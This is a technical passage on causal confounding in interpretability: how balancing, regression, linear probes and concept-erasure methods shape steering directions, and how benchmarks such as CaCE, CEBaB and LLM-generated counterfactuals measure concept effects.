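Two datasets can hold the same covariate fixed and still give very different results. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words, so researchers test them on high-overlap pairs where the answer is no. The model got 93.6% of these pairs right when they came from an ordinary dataset and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a purpose-built test. Changing the answer while keeping the words requires changing something else, and many HANS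 pairs depend on the passive voice or on words like "probably". Similarly, curt replies that match polite ones in length will also differ from them in whatever content replaces the polite phrases.

### Subsampling and reweighting

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, treat dropping, duplicating and reweighting examples as one operation. Each makes C and Z independent by multiplying the probability of each combination of the two by P(C)P(Z) / P(C, Z), the reciprocal of Cho's ratio. Making the two sets the same size doesn't do this, since most polite replies could still concern refunds.

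If Z is a mediator, the operation gives the direct effect averaged over the overall mix of lengths, provided nothing else affects both length and the activation. Schrouff and colleagues prove that in many graphs the operation is not equivalent to deleting the arrow from politeness to length. In the example where replies are long because of politeness or detail, deleting the arrow would leave polite and curt replies equally detailed, whereas balancing length makes the polite ones less detailed.

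Their experiments test how far balancing helps a trained classifier. In one, a network judges whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5, and a band of coloured noise at the top of the image correlates with the answer. A network trained on the skewed images had 72% accuracy on images without the correlation, and 38% on its worst group. Balancing raised these figures to 88% and 84%. When the images also contained a green cross that correlated with the answer, balancing only the colour gave 65% and 56%. When the colour depended jointly on the answer and the other factor, accuracy on the worst group was zero despite the balancing.

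### Regression adjustment

A team can also keep every text, fit **h** = constant + **α**C + **β**Z separately for each coordinate of **h**, and use **α** as the direction. In the refund data, this gives **a**. When Z is a mediator, this gives the direct effect, as balancing does, and is equally exposed to collider bias.

Regression can handle dozens of covariates because it doesn't require both polite and curt texts for every combination of them. Where one kind is missing, it extrapolates by assuming that the contributions of politeness and the covariates add. If they don't, it averages the politeness effect across topics with weights the team may not expect. Each topic's weight is its size times its polite share times its curt share, so a topic that splits evenly gets almost three times the weight of an equally large topic that splits 90 to 10.

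A variant regresses the activations on Z alone, subtracts the fitted part and then takes difference-in-means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this variant and others on medical images. In the refund model it gives 0.64**a**, which points in the right direction but is too short because refund replies are more polite than average, so the regression on Z removes some politeness along with the topic.

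### A probe controls for the rest of the activation

A linear probe is a regression in the opposite direction, from activation to concept. A regression coefficient measures association with the other inputs held fixed, and here the other inputs are all the other dimensions of the activation. Up to scale, a least-squares probe has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two sets and Σ is the covariance of the activations within them. Difference-in-means is the same formula without Σ⁻¹. It looks at each dimension on its own.

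In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers that a linear classifier can weight an irrelevant channel as heavily as a relevant one. Suppose one channel records x1 = C + d and another records x2 = d, where C is the signal of interest and d is a strong distractor such as a heartbeat. x2 alone contains no information about C, but x1 − x2 equals C exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Difference-in-means gives (1, 0), because d has the same average whether or not C is present.

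The causal graph here is C → x1 ← d → x2. Because x1 is a collider, x2 becomes informative about C once the classifier holds x1 fixed. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that.

The correction is useful for detection but becomes a side effect in steering. Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises x1 by one and lowers x2 by one, which is what would happen if C rose by two and d fell by one. Suppose C is politeness, d is length, and the team has balanced length perfectly. If one dimension responds to both and another only to length, the probe still puts a negative weight on the length dimension, and steering with it pushes the model towards shorter text. Balancing the dataset can't prevent this,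 because the effect doesn't depend on a difference in length between the sets.

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the channels are correlated and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, the second has 0.04, and the weighted combination has 0.92. They also show that multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data gives a pattern, which shows how the data change with the signal. Here the pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

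For a least-squares probe, the pattern equals the difference-in-means direction up to scale, so the conversion doesn't remove confounding. On the refund data, with noise of variance 0.25 in each coordinate, the probe's weights are **a** + 0.37**b** and the conversion restores **a** + 0.6**b**. The weights have a smaller topic component because the probe partly controls for topic, even if nobody recorded the topic. With noise of variance 0.01, the probe controls for topic almost fully, and its coefficient on **b** falls to 0.04. If Z is length and a mediator, the same control is overcontrol, even though the team didn't choose to control for length.

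Most probes use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which weakens this control. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink and their direction moves towards the difference-in-means direction. The penalty's strength therefore affects how strongly the probe controls for covariates, although teams usually set it by held-out accuracy.

There is only a little evidence on which vector steers better. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed both vectors from the same data for six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. Difference-in-means did better than the probe on three concepts, worse on one and equally well on two. Each concept had 50 test prompts, and most of the gaps amount to three prompts or fewer. The largest gap was for coordination with other AIs, where steering raised the share of outputs in the intended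 direction by 38 percentage points with difference-in-means and by 24 with the probe.

### Projecting the covariate out afterwards

The team can estimate a topic direction and remove it instead of balancing topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* removes a known topic direction in its topic-skew test. The result depends on which topic direction the team removes and how they remove it.

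*LEACE* (2023) is the standard reference for linear erasure, which prevents every linear classifier from detecting a property in the activations. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the property. It also derives the smallest change to the activations, in squared distance, that makes these means equal. For a binary property Z, the method amounts to predicting Z from the activations by linear regression, regressing the activations on that prediction, and keeping the residuals.

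Refund replies also differ from other replies in politeness, so the difference between their means is **b** + 0.6**a**. Erasing it removes politeness along with topic. A simpler method subtracts the steering vector's component along this difference, which turns **a** + 0.6**b** into a multiple of **a** − 0.6**b**. Steering with the new vector pushes the model away from refunds as strongly as the original vector pushed it towards them.

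The table compares the directions the methods produce on the refund data, with noise of variance 0.25. Each direction is rescaled so that **a** has coefficient 1. For the erasure methods, the direction is the difference-in-means of the edited activations.

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Plain difference-in-means | **a** + 0.6**b** |
| Subsampling, reweighting or regression on Z | **a** |
| Least-squares probe | **a** + 0.37**b** |
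| Right-angle projection, Z direction from all texts | **a** − 0.6**b** |
| LEACE on Z | **a** − 0.37**b** |
| Right-angle projection, Z direction from within each set | **a** |
| TC-LEACE on Z | **a** + 0.3**b** |
| SPLICE on Z, preserving C | **a** + 0.6**b** |

To estimate a topic direction within each set, we compare refund replies with other replies among the polite ones, do the same among the curt ones, and average the two results. Politeness doesn't vary within a set, so this gives **b** alone. Projecting out **b** matches balancing only because **a** and **b** are at right angles in the model. If their cosine were 0.5, projecting out **b** would turn **a** into **a** − 0.5**b**, whereas balancing would leave **a** unchanged.

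SPLICE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), erases one property while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. That covariance is proportional to the difference-in-means vector, so a team that erases topic while preserving politeness gets back the politeness vector it started with, including its topic component. Holstege and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after LEACE, SPLICE or right-angle projection, because all three remove the same direction. The three methods still give different difference-in-means vectors, as the table shows, so comparing retrained probes would not reveal that SPLICE kept the topic component.

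He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which splits the covariance between activation and covariate into a part within the classes of the main label and a part that runs through that label, and erases only the first part. They call the second part "mediated", but the split uses only covariances, so it is the same whether politeness causes Z or Z causes politeness. With no noise, TC-LEACE leaves difference-in-means at **a** + 0.6**b**, which is correct for length, a mediator, but wrong for topic, a confounder.

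He and colleagues prove that when the label and covariate are associated and the covariate is erased across the whole dataset, any linear score that still predicts the label must carry some information about the covariate within the classes. In the refund model without noise, LEACE puts polite replies at 0.4 along **a** if they concern refunds and at 1 if they don't, and curt replies at −0.6 and 0 respectively. Refund replies and other replies both average 0.2, but among polite replies the position along **a** still identifies the topic.

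The same happened with 19,237 chest X-rays, where 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE had erased tube status, classifiers predicted it less accurately from the image vectors than they could have from the diagnosis alone, a result that would pass a common privacy check. But they could still detect it among images with the same diagnosis. A team that erases topic should therefore test for it separately among the polite and the curt replies. A linear probe for topic across both sets combined fails by construction on the data used to fit LEACE.

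### The rest of the activation as a control

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, makes the control explicit. The paper's question comes from social science: if an agency answers citizens in a more respectful tone, how do they react? Sood proposes to measure tone inside a language model, in these steps:

1. Collect minimal pairs that differ mainly in respectfulness, and subtract the activations within each pair.
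2. Take the few directions, perhaps one to ten, that account for most of these differences. Together they form the concept subspace.
3. Split the activation of every real letter into its coordinates in the subspace, z, and everything at right angles to it, r.
4. Regress the citizens' reactions on z while controlling for r and for background covariates, using machine learning to fit the controls flexibly.

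The result is the effect of moving along z with r held fixed. Sood points out that r is itself a function of the text. If respectful tone acts partly through something in r, such as length, controlling for r excludes that part of the effect from the estimate. If something unobserved influences both z and r, controlling for r can open a collider path. Sood doesn't recommend for or against the control in general, but asks researchers to state which effect they want.

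Sood also constrains steering to the subspace, which keeps r the same at the edited layer. The corresponding properties of the output can still change. If the model writes a more respectful letter, it will probably also be longer, as it would be if a person wrote it.

Before using the subspace, a researcher checks for leakage by measuring the change in length, sentiment, perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) and topic score within each pair, and correlating these changes with movement along the concept subspace. The researcher also checks whether a few directions explain most of the differences, whether random halves of the pairs give similar subspaces, and whether z tracks human ratings of the concept. If these checks fail, the researcher should conclude that the model has no clean subspace for the concept.

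The leakage check can miss a length difference that is similar in every pair. If the editors add about ten words in each pair, the change in length barely varies, so the correlation can be near zero even though the direction includes the effect of those ten words. The average change in length therefore matters as well as the correlation. A positive result doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because politeness is supposed to lengthen a reply if length is a mediator.

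Sood's paper proposes a framework but reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often real concepts would pass. Its assumption that z still varies among texts with similar r looks particularly hard to meet. r has nearly as many dimensions as the whole activation, often thousands, and language models tend to spread a concept over many of them, so r may almost determine z. Texts with similar r would then differ little in z, which leaves little to compare.

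### Running out of comparable texts

The same shortage, which statisticians call a lack of overlap, affects every method that compares like with like. Suppose a team has 1,000 polite and 1,000 curt replies and wants to balance ten yes-or-no covariates exactly. The covariates form 1,024 combinations, with an average of about two replies in each. Even if all combinations are equally common and unrelated to politeness, exact subsampling keeps only about 940 of the 2,000 replies. With fifteen covariates, it keeps about 60. Reweighting can't help where a combination has only polite replies, and regression can estimate the difference there only by assuming that effects add.

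*When More is Less* (2023) measured the effect of balancing in hospital data, with the hospital as the covariate. Balancing improved the model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data from another hospital had hurt it. It made the model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the added data had helped, probably because balancing discarded examples. Both results are for a single covariate, and balancing more covariates should do more damage.

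A team with many covariates can balance the few that are clearly confounders and use regression for the rest. Or it can write new pairs, so that it doesn't have to search for matching examples.

### Balancing away the signal

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that both too little and too much balancing fail. They give a toy sentiment dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often under both labels. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but the pairs alone determine the label, so the model would have nothing left to learn. In general, if no text is longer than n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes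 the whole signal.

Difference-in-means can reach the limit sooner. If each word contributed independently to the activation, the four phrases would already give a zero vector, because each word appears once on each side.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that full balancing is undesirable in principle. Readers rely on default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model can't learn these assumptions from a dataset without such correlations.

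They grant in a footnote that balancing removes some spurious correlations and improves generalisation. They object to trying to remove all of them, which the causal rule doesn't require. Under that rule, a team should balance topic because topic influences politeness, but needn't balance "thank you", because thanking people is one way a reply is polite. A dataset with equal thanks on both sides would measure a different concept.

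Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for sentiment classifiers between irrelevant features, such as the director's name in a film review, and features that are necessary but don't determine the sentiment alone, such as the word "not". They report that balancing the training data has shown promise for both kinds, but that erasing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its accuracy. This favours balancing texts over projecting out directions when the team isn't sure of a covariate's role, although the evidence concerns classification accuracy, not steering.

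A covariate's link to the label can be partly necessary and partly an accident of how the data was collected. For classifiers, *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) proposes estimating a feature's causal effect on the label and training the model to match it, instead of forcing the effect to zero. The same idea applies to a contrastive dataset if it is subsampled until the length gap equals the gap that politeness itself produces (0.25 in the earlier example). Both approaches need an estimate of the causal effect, and a bad estimate can give a worse result than either leaving the covariate alone or removing it.

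## Measured concept effects against correlations: CaCE and CEBaB

A team needs a measured causal effect before it can subsample a length gap down to its causal size. For a model that reads images or text, researchers usually change one concept in the input, leave the rest alone and record how much the output changes. Two papers established this approach. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the measure and tested it on images, and Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark for text. Both papers measure effects on a classifier's output, such as the probability it gives to a label, so they apply to activation directions only by analogy. The analogy is close because the correlational baseline in both papers is difference-in-means applied to outputs.

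### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues begin with a classifier that labels photographs. Suppose cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of a photograph would leave the classifier's bicycle score almost unchanged. Comparing photographs that contain cars with other photographs that don't would still show a large difference in the bicycle score, because the photographs with cars usually contain bicycles too.

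Their causal graph has an arrow from every concept (car, bicycle, night-time) to the image, and one arrow from the image to the classifier's output. Written as a program, it has two steps. The first draws all the concepts together, which is how cars and bicycles can come to be correlated. The second turns the concepts and some random noise into an image. An intervention runs the first step, overwrites one concept and then runs the second. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, of a concept C on a classifier f is

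E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

If we put the activation on a reply in place of f(image), this becomes the target for the politeness direction.

The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this might fail for mutually exclusive concepts, such as day and night. Their paper doesn't discuss mediators, but the assumption also determines how CaCE treats them. Suppose the listed concepts are politeness and length, and politeness makes replies longer. The first step draws both concepts, so overwriting politeness afterwards leaves length at its old value, and CaCE is a direct effect. If length isn't listed, the second step produces it along with the words, so a polite reply comes out longer and CaCE includes the effect of the extra length. The same formula can therefore give a direct or a total effect, depending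 on which concepts the researcher lists.

Goyal and colleagues doubt that back-door adjustment would work for natural images, because in most cases nobody can account for every common cause of a concept and the rest of the image. Adjusting for the pixels instead doesn't solve this, because the pixels are downstream of the concepts, just as the words of a reply are downstream of its politeness. Even a covariate as harmless as topic can cause this problem if the team measures it by running a classifier over the replies. A classifier that has learned to associate apologies with refund complaints will score polite and curt replies differently within the same thread, and balancing its scores will remove some of the difference in politeness. Taking the topic label from the customer's message avoids this.

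### Coloured bars

For a test with known answers, Goyal and colleagues drew images that each contain one bar, horizontal or vertical, and red or green. They trained a small network to report the orientation and varied how strongly colour went with it. Because they controlled the drawing, they could redraw every test image in the other colour and calculate the effect of colour exactly. They compared this with the conditional difference, which they call ConExp:

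E[f(image) | C = 1] − E[f(image) | C = 0].

This is CaCE without the do-operator. With activations in place of outputs, it is difference-in-means.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

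In the first row the network ignores colour, yet the conditional difference is 0.21. If half the bars are horizontal, then 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so a network that always gets the orientation right will give red bars an average "horizontal" score 0.2 higher than green bars. The same calculation gives 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64 for the other rows, close to the reported values. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answer. In the second row, the conditional difference would be 0.98 for a network that looked only at orientation, and about the same for one that looked only at colour. For an accurate classifier, the conditional difference therefore mostly reflects the dataset.

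The results were similar with more realistic images. Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object, such as a dog, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two rooms because classifiers confuse them. With easier pairs, the classifier learned to ignore the object, and the true effect was zero. When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13 and the conditional difference was 0.23. At 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the conditional difference was 0.84. The overestimate was proportionately smaller with the stronger correlation because the classifier relied more on the object.

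Colour can have a true effect of zero on the output and still affect the activations, because the network could represent colour in its early layers and ignore it later. Suppose the output were a linear function of the activation, with weights **r**. The conditional difference in outputs would then equal the dot product of **r** with the difference-in-means vector, so any component of that vector orthogonal to **r** wouldn't affect the difference in outputs. An output test can therefore detect unwanted components in a direction without being able to rule them out.

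### A concept vector in the comparison

The last column of the table comes closer to a concept direction. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works as follows:

1. Collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer, and use its direction as the concept vector.
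3. For each image of some class, such as zebras, calculate whether a tiny step along this vector would raise the class score.
4. Report the share of images for which it would.

The score is on a different scale from CaCE. A concept with no effect should raise the class score for about half the images, so Kim and colleagues test the score against 0.5. The 0.76 in the first row is therefore an excess of 0.26, which is a share of images rather than a change in probability. The score also ignores the size of each change, so a tiny positive slope for every image gives 1.00.

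This leaves two explanations for a high score when the network ignores colour. Goyal and colleagues found a score of 1.0 on a version of the bars with a 90/10 split, where the network gave the same answer for both colours. They think the correlation probably misled the method. If the red examples were mostly horizontal, the vector for "red" would contain some "horizontal", and a step along it would raise the network's output for horizontal bars. But a tiny, consistent sensitivity to colour would also give a score of 1.0, even if the vector contained no "horizontal". To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could compute the vector again from red and green examples with equal shares of each orientation. Kim and colleagues' method allows this because the concept examples need not come from the network's training data.

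Their significance test would not reveal the problem. It retrains the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and requires consistent scores. This guards against a vector that reflects chance. But every run uses the same concept examples, so a correlation within those examples affects every run in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also give an example where it is unclear whether anything needs correcting. They made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues connect with ties and suits. If becoming an executive leads people to wear suits, clothing is a mediator and belongs in the total effect. But clothing should be balanced if the link came only from sampling, because the image collection favoured executives in suits.

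### Estimating the effect with generated images

Outside such controlled datasets, nobody can redraw an image with one concept changed. Goyal and colleagues approximate the change with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into an image. Both also receive the class label and the concept as inputs, so a user can generate a version of the image with a different concept by changing the decoder's concept input.

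One estimator uses only the decoder. It draws a random short vector and decodes it with and without the concept, keeping the class label the same. It then averages the difference in the classifier's scores for the two images over many draws. On the bars, the estimates were 0.02, 0.59, 0.49 and 0.44, against true effects of 0.00, 0.58, 0.47 and 0.39. The other estimator encodes a real image, decodes it with the concept flipped and compares the classifier's scores for the real and generated images. It did much worse on the bars, giving 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58 and 0.04 where it was 0.39. Both estimators were accurate on a dataset of coloured digits.

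The generator learns from the same skewed images as the classifier, and Goyal and colleagues warn that it may produce cars when asked for bicycles. Using a language model to rewrite curt replies politely carries the same risk. If most of the polite text in its training data comes from customer service, its rewrites may also sound like customer service, and the pairs will then differ in that style as well as in politeness.

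Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The positive check treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the coloured digits, the score is the average absolute change over ten class probabilities, so moving all the probability from one digit to another gives the maximum, 0.2. They obtained 0.152. The null check adds a dummy concept to each image by coin toss, which should have no effect, and they obtained 0.003. They say that failing a check suggests substantial error, but passing doesn't show the estimate is correct.

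Neither check is a very demanding test for confounding, since the conditional difference would pass both. An accurate classifier's output differs greatly between classes, and a coin toss correlates with nothing. A harder null check would use something that correlates with the concept but that the concept can't have affected. The politeness team could use the customer's message, which was written before the reply. The team can run the language model on the messages alone and subtract the average activation for messages that received curt replies from the average for those that received polite ones. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the two sets already differed before anyone chose how polite to be.

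### Removing a concept from a text model

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) brought the approach to language in *CausaLM*. Rewriting a text with only one concept changed was hard to automate at the time, so they changed the model's representation of the text instead. They continued training BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, on its usual tasks and added two more goals. One trained BERT to make a chosen concept, such as gender, hard to predict from its activations, and the other trained it to keep a control concept, such as race, easy to predict. They then trained one classifier on the ordinary BERT and another on the altered one, and took the average absolute difference between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities as the concept's effect.

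CausaLM uses control concepts to deal with confounding. If gender and race were correlated in the texts, training BERT to forget gender could also remove information about race, and the estimate would include the effects of both. The researcher has to choose the control concepts from a causal graph.

Feder and colleagues tested CausaLM on texts for which they could produce both versions. They used sentence templates for gender and race, and for adjectives they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews. CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the true effect in all nine experiments. For adjectives in the balanced dataset, the true effect was 0.397 and CausaLM estimated 0.385.

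The conditional difference for the same dataset was 0.01. It was too low in seven of the nine experiments, whereas in the image experiments it was nearly always too high. The shortfall also appears in the balanced datasets, so confounding probably isn't the main reason. The true effect is the average of the absolute change in each text, while the conditional difference averages first and then takes the absolute value. Deleting "lovely" makes a review less positive and deleting "awful" makes one less negative, so the changes largely cancel when averaged with their signs but not when averaged as absolute values. Difference-in-means also averages first, so a concept that pushes activations one way in praise and the opposite way in complaints can almost vanish from the vector, even without confounding.

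Feder and colleagues also tried iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the concept and projects out the direction it finds. INLP overestimated the effect of gender and race every time. For gender in the balanced dataset, it estimated an effect of 0.313, when the true effect was 0.086. They suggest that INLP also removes information about the control concepts, which the method isn't designed to preserve.

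In an appendix, Feder and colleagues consider a concept that causes another one. A patient's depression influences the treatment a doctor recommends, and both influence the doctor's note. If CausaLM removes depression from the representation, the estimate combines depression's direct effect with its effect through the recommendation. Naming the recommendation as a control concept would not separate the two effects. Feder and colleagues say training could not preserve all the information about the recommendation while removing depression, because the recommendation carries information about the depression.

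### Restaurant reviews edited by people

CEBaB used human editing instead of templates and deletions. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Each edit targeted one of four aspects of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise). The worker had to make the review positive or negative about that aspect, or remove any opinion of it, and keep everything else constant. Five people then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

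In the paper's toy example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. The rating falls to two stars if an edit changes the lobster to terrible, and to three if an edit removes any mention of the lobster.

For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the goal. In 176 cases, two workers received the same review and goal, and most of the resulting pairs differed by at most one star in rating. But some edits changed more than the intended aspect. Two edits of the same review were meant to differ only in ambiance, but one begins "We hated our afternoon" and the other "We loved our afternoon". The ambiance label changes from negative to no stated opinion, and the rating rises from one star to five, compared with an average rise of 0.91 stars for that label change.

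An edit pair is two versions of one review, either two edits or the original and an edit, that differ in a single aspect label. The average difference in rating within these pairs estimates the aspect's causal effect on the rating. The same calculation with a classifier's predicted ratings gives the aspect's effect on the classifier. The table shows both effects for a change from negative to positive, using a BERT classifier trained to predict star ratings.

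| Aspect | Effect on human ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two sets of effects align well for food and noise, but service influences BERT about 45% more than it influences people. One possible reason is that restaurants with good service also tend to have good food, so the classifier learned to treat praise for the waiter as partial evidence about the meal. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets well aligned overall.

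Edit pairs would also provide a reference for activation directions. A researcher could subtract activations within the food pairs, average the differences, and compare the resulting vector with the difference-in-means vector from unedited reviews. Abraham and colleagues instead use the pairs to score methods for explaining a classifier's output.

### Scoring explanations against the edits

The individual causal concept effect is the classifier's output on the edited review minus its output on the original. For a classifier that predicts a rating from one to five stars, the effect consists of five changes in probability. An explanation method has to estimate these changes without seeing the edited text. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the measured effects, and Abraham and colleagues report three kinds of distance. Cosine distance compares only direction, and is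 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for no relation. Euclidean distance reflects both direction and size, and the third compares only size.

The baseline is a form of matching. To estimate how the classifier's output would change if the food in a review became bad, it finds a different, unedited review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the output on the first review from the output on the second.

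The S-Learner, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from medical and economic research, trains one simple model to predict the classifier's output from the four aspect labels. It then predicts the output for two values of the food label, keeping the other three labels fixed, and takes the difference. The "S" stands for "single" because one model covers both values of the cause, as *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) explains. Epidemiologists call the same procedure g-computation. When the model is linear and the outcome is an activation, it is the regression adjustment described earlier. Including the other aspects as inputs controls for confounding, so the effect of good service isn't attributed to the food label.

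These are the errors for the five-star BERT classifier. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts.

| Method | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Conditional difference | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
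| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The matched review did better than most of the purpose-built methods. It estimated size best and practically tied with INLP on direction, while the S-Learner had the lowest Euclidean distance. Abraham and colleagues call the results "starkly negative" for explanation methods. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) built on the baseline's success by training a second model to imitate a classifier's behaviour on texts that approximate true counterfactuals.

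For someone choosing covariates, the comparison between the conditional difference and the S-Learner is more useful than the overall ranking. Neither method uses the classifier's internals, and the main difference is that the S-Learner accounts for the other aspects. Its error was lower on all three measures, including direction, where it was 0.63 compared with 0.72 for the conditional difference. This fits the prediction that balancing confounders helps, although the S-Learner also adapts its estimate to each review's labels, which could explain part of the improvement.

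The other comparisons are less fair. Matching and the S-Learner are given the specific change to estimate, and they use predicted labels for all four aspects. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect from the text, and in this test CausaLM controlled for just one of the other aspects. TCAV was at a further disadvantage because its concept vector separated reviews that express an opinion about the food, good or bad, from reviews that express none. Such a vector represents whether a review mentions the food, and mentioning it raises some ratings and lowers others. Its cosine distance of 1.00 is therefore about what we should expect, and is little evidence of how a vector contrasting good food with bad would perform.

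The scores also don't measure what a concept direction needs, because a direction is an average over many texts and CEBaB penalises a method for each review it misjudges. A method that gets the average effect right can still score badly because the effect varies between reviews. An estimate from a single matched review includes that review's quirks, even if they would cancel out over many matches. Abraham and colleagues define an error for average effects too, but don't report the methods' results on it.

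### Four mediators that cannot test the rule about mediators

The four aspects in CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues call "mediating concepts", mediate between the dining experience and the review. The experience determines how good the food and the service were, and these determine what the diner writes. CEBaB doesn't test how to treat mediators, because the causes under study are the aspects themselves and the graph has no arrows from one aspect to another. If the food gets worse, the service, ambiance and noise stay the same.

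None of food's effect on the review passes through the other aspects, so with respect to them its direct effect equals its total effect. Holding service fixed therefore removes none of food's effect. Service is a confounder for that effect because of the path food ← experience → service → review, and holding service fixed blocks this path. The same reasoning applies to every pair of aspects, so on CEBaB it is always right to balance the other three. Matching and the S-Learner both do so. A method that balanced every covariate it could find, without distinguishing confounders from mediators, would do no harm as long as the covariates were these four aspects.

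Real restaurants may not follow this graph. A loud room can spoil the ambiance, so noise may affect the review partly through ambiance. If the room had been quieter, the diner might also have described a nicer ambiance. CEBaB contains no such text, because the workers had to keep the other aspects constant. Its reference value for noise is therefore the direct effect, so a method that correctly estimated the total effect would look less accurate.

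CEBaB has no labels for review length, and its instructions don't require workers to preserve it. The easiest way to remove an opinion about the food is to delete the clause that contains it, which shortens the review. If the classifier responds to length, the measured effect includes that response. CEBaB therefore holds three possible mediators fixed but lets length vary, and it has no second set of edits that would show how much this choice matters.

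Testing the rule about mediators requires texts in which one concept causes another, with the effect measured both ways. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB for having "no hierarchical structure" among its concepts. They generate texts from explicit causal graphs, so changing one concept also changes the concepts it causes.

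## Holding mediators fixed or letting them change: tests with explicit causal graphs

If politeness makes replies longer, someone who rewrites a curt reply politely has to decide whether to let it grow. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, give a rule for such cases. They ask a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed, and they derive the instructions from a causal graph:

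- Tell the model to keep the confounders fixed.
- Don't tell it to keep mediators or colliders fixed. The prompt can mention that these might change as a result of the edit.
- Add the mediators to the fixed list only if the direct effect is wanted.

In their example, a patient writes to an online doctor about a bad cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste. One disease causes the cough and the loss of taste, another causes the sore throat, and coughing can also make the throat sore. Loss of taste is a confounder for the effect of the cough, and the sore throat is a mediator. To get the direct effect, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep both other symptoms fixed, and it changed only the cough. To get the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and told it that a cough could affect the throat. GPT-4 left the sore throat much the same in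 one rewrite and made it milder in another.

That variation may be realistic, since a milder cough would ease the sore throat in some people and not others. But the average over many rewrites is correct only if GPT-4 softens the sore throat as often as a milder cough would. Gat and colleagues warn that it may not, and suggest reweighting the rewrites to match the true probability. This requires knowing that probability, just as partial balancing requires knowing how much of a length gap politeness causes.

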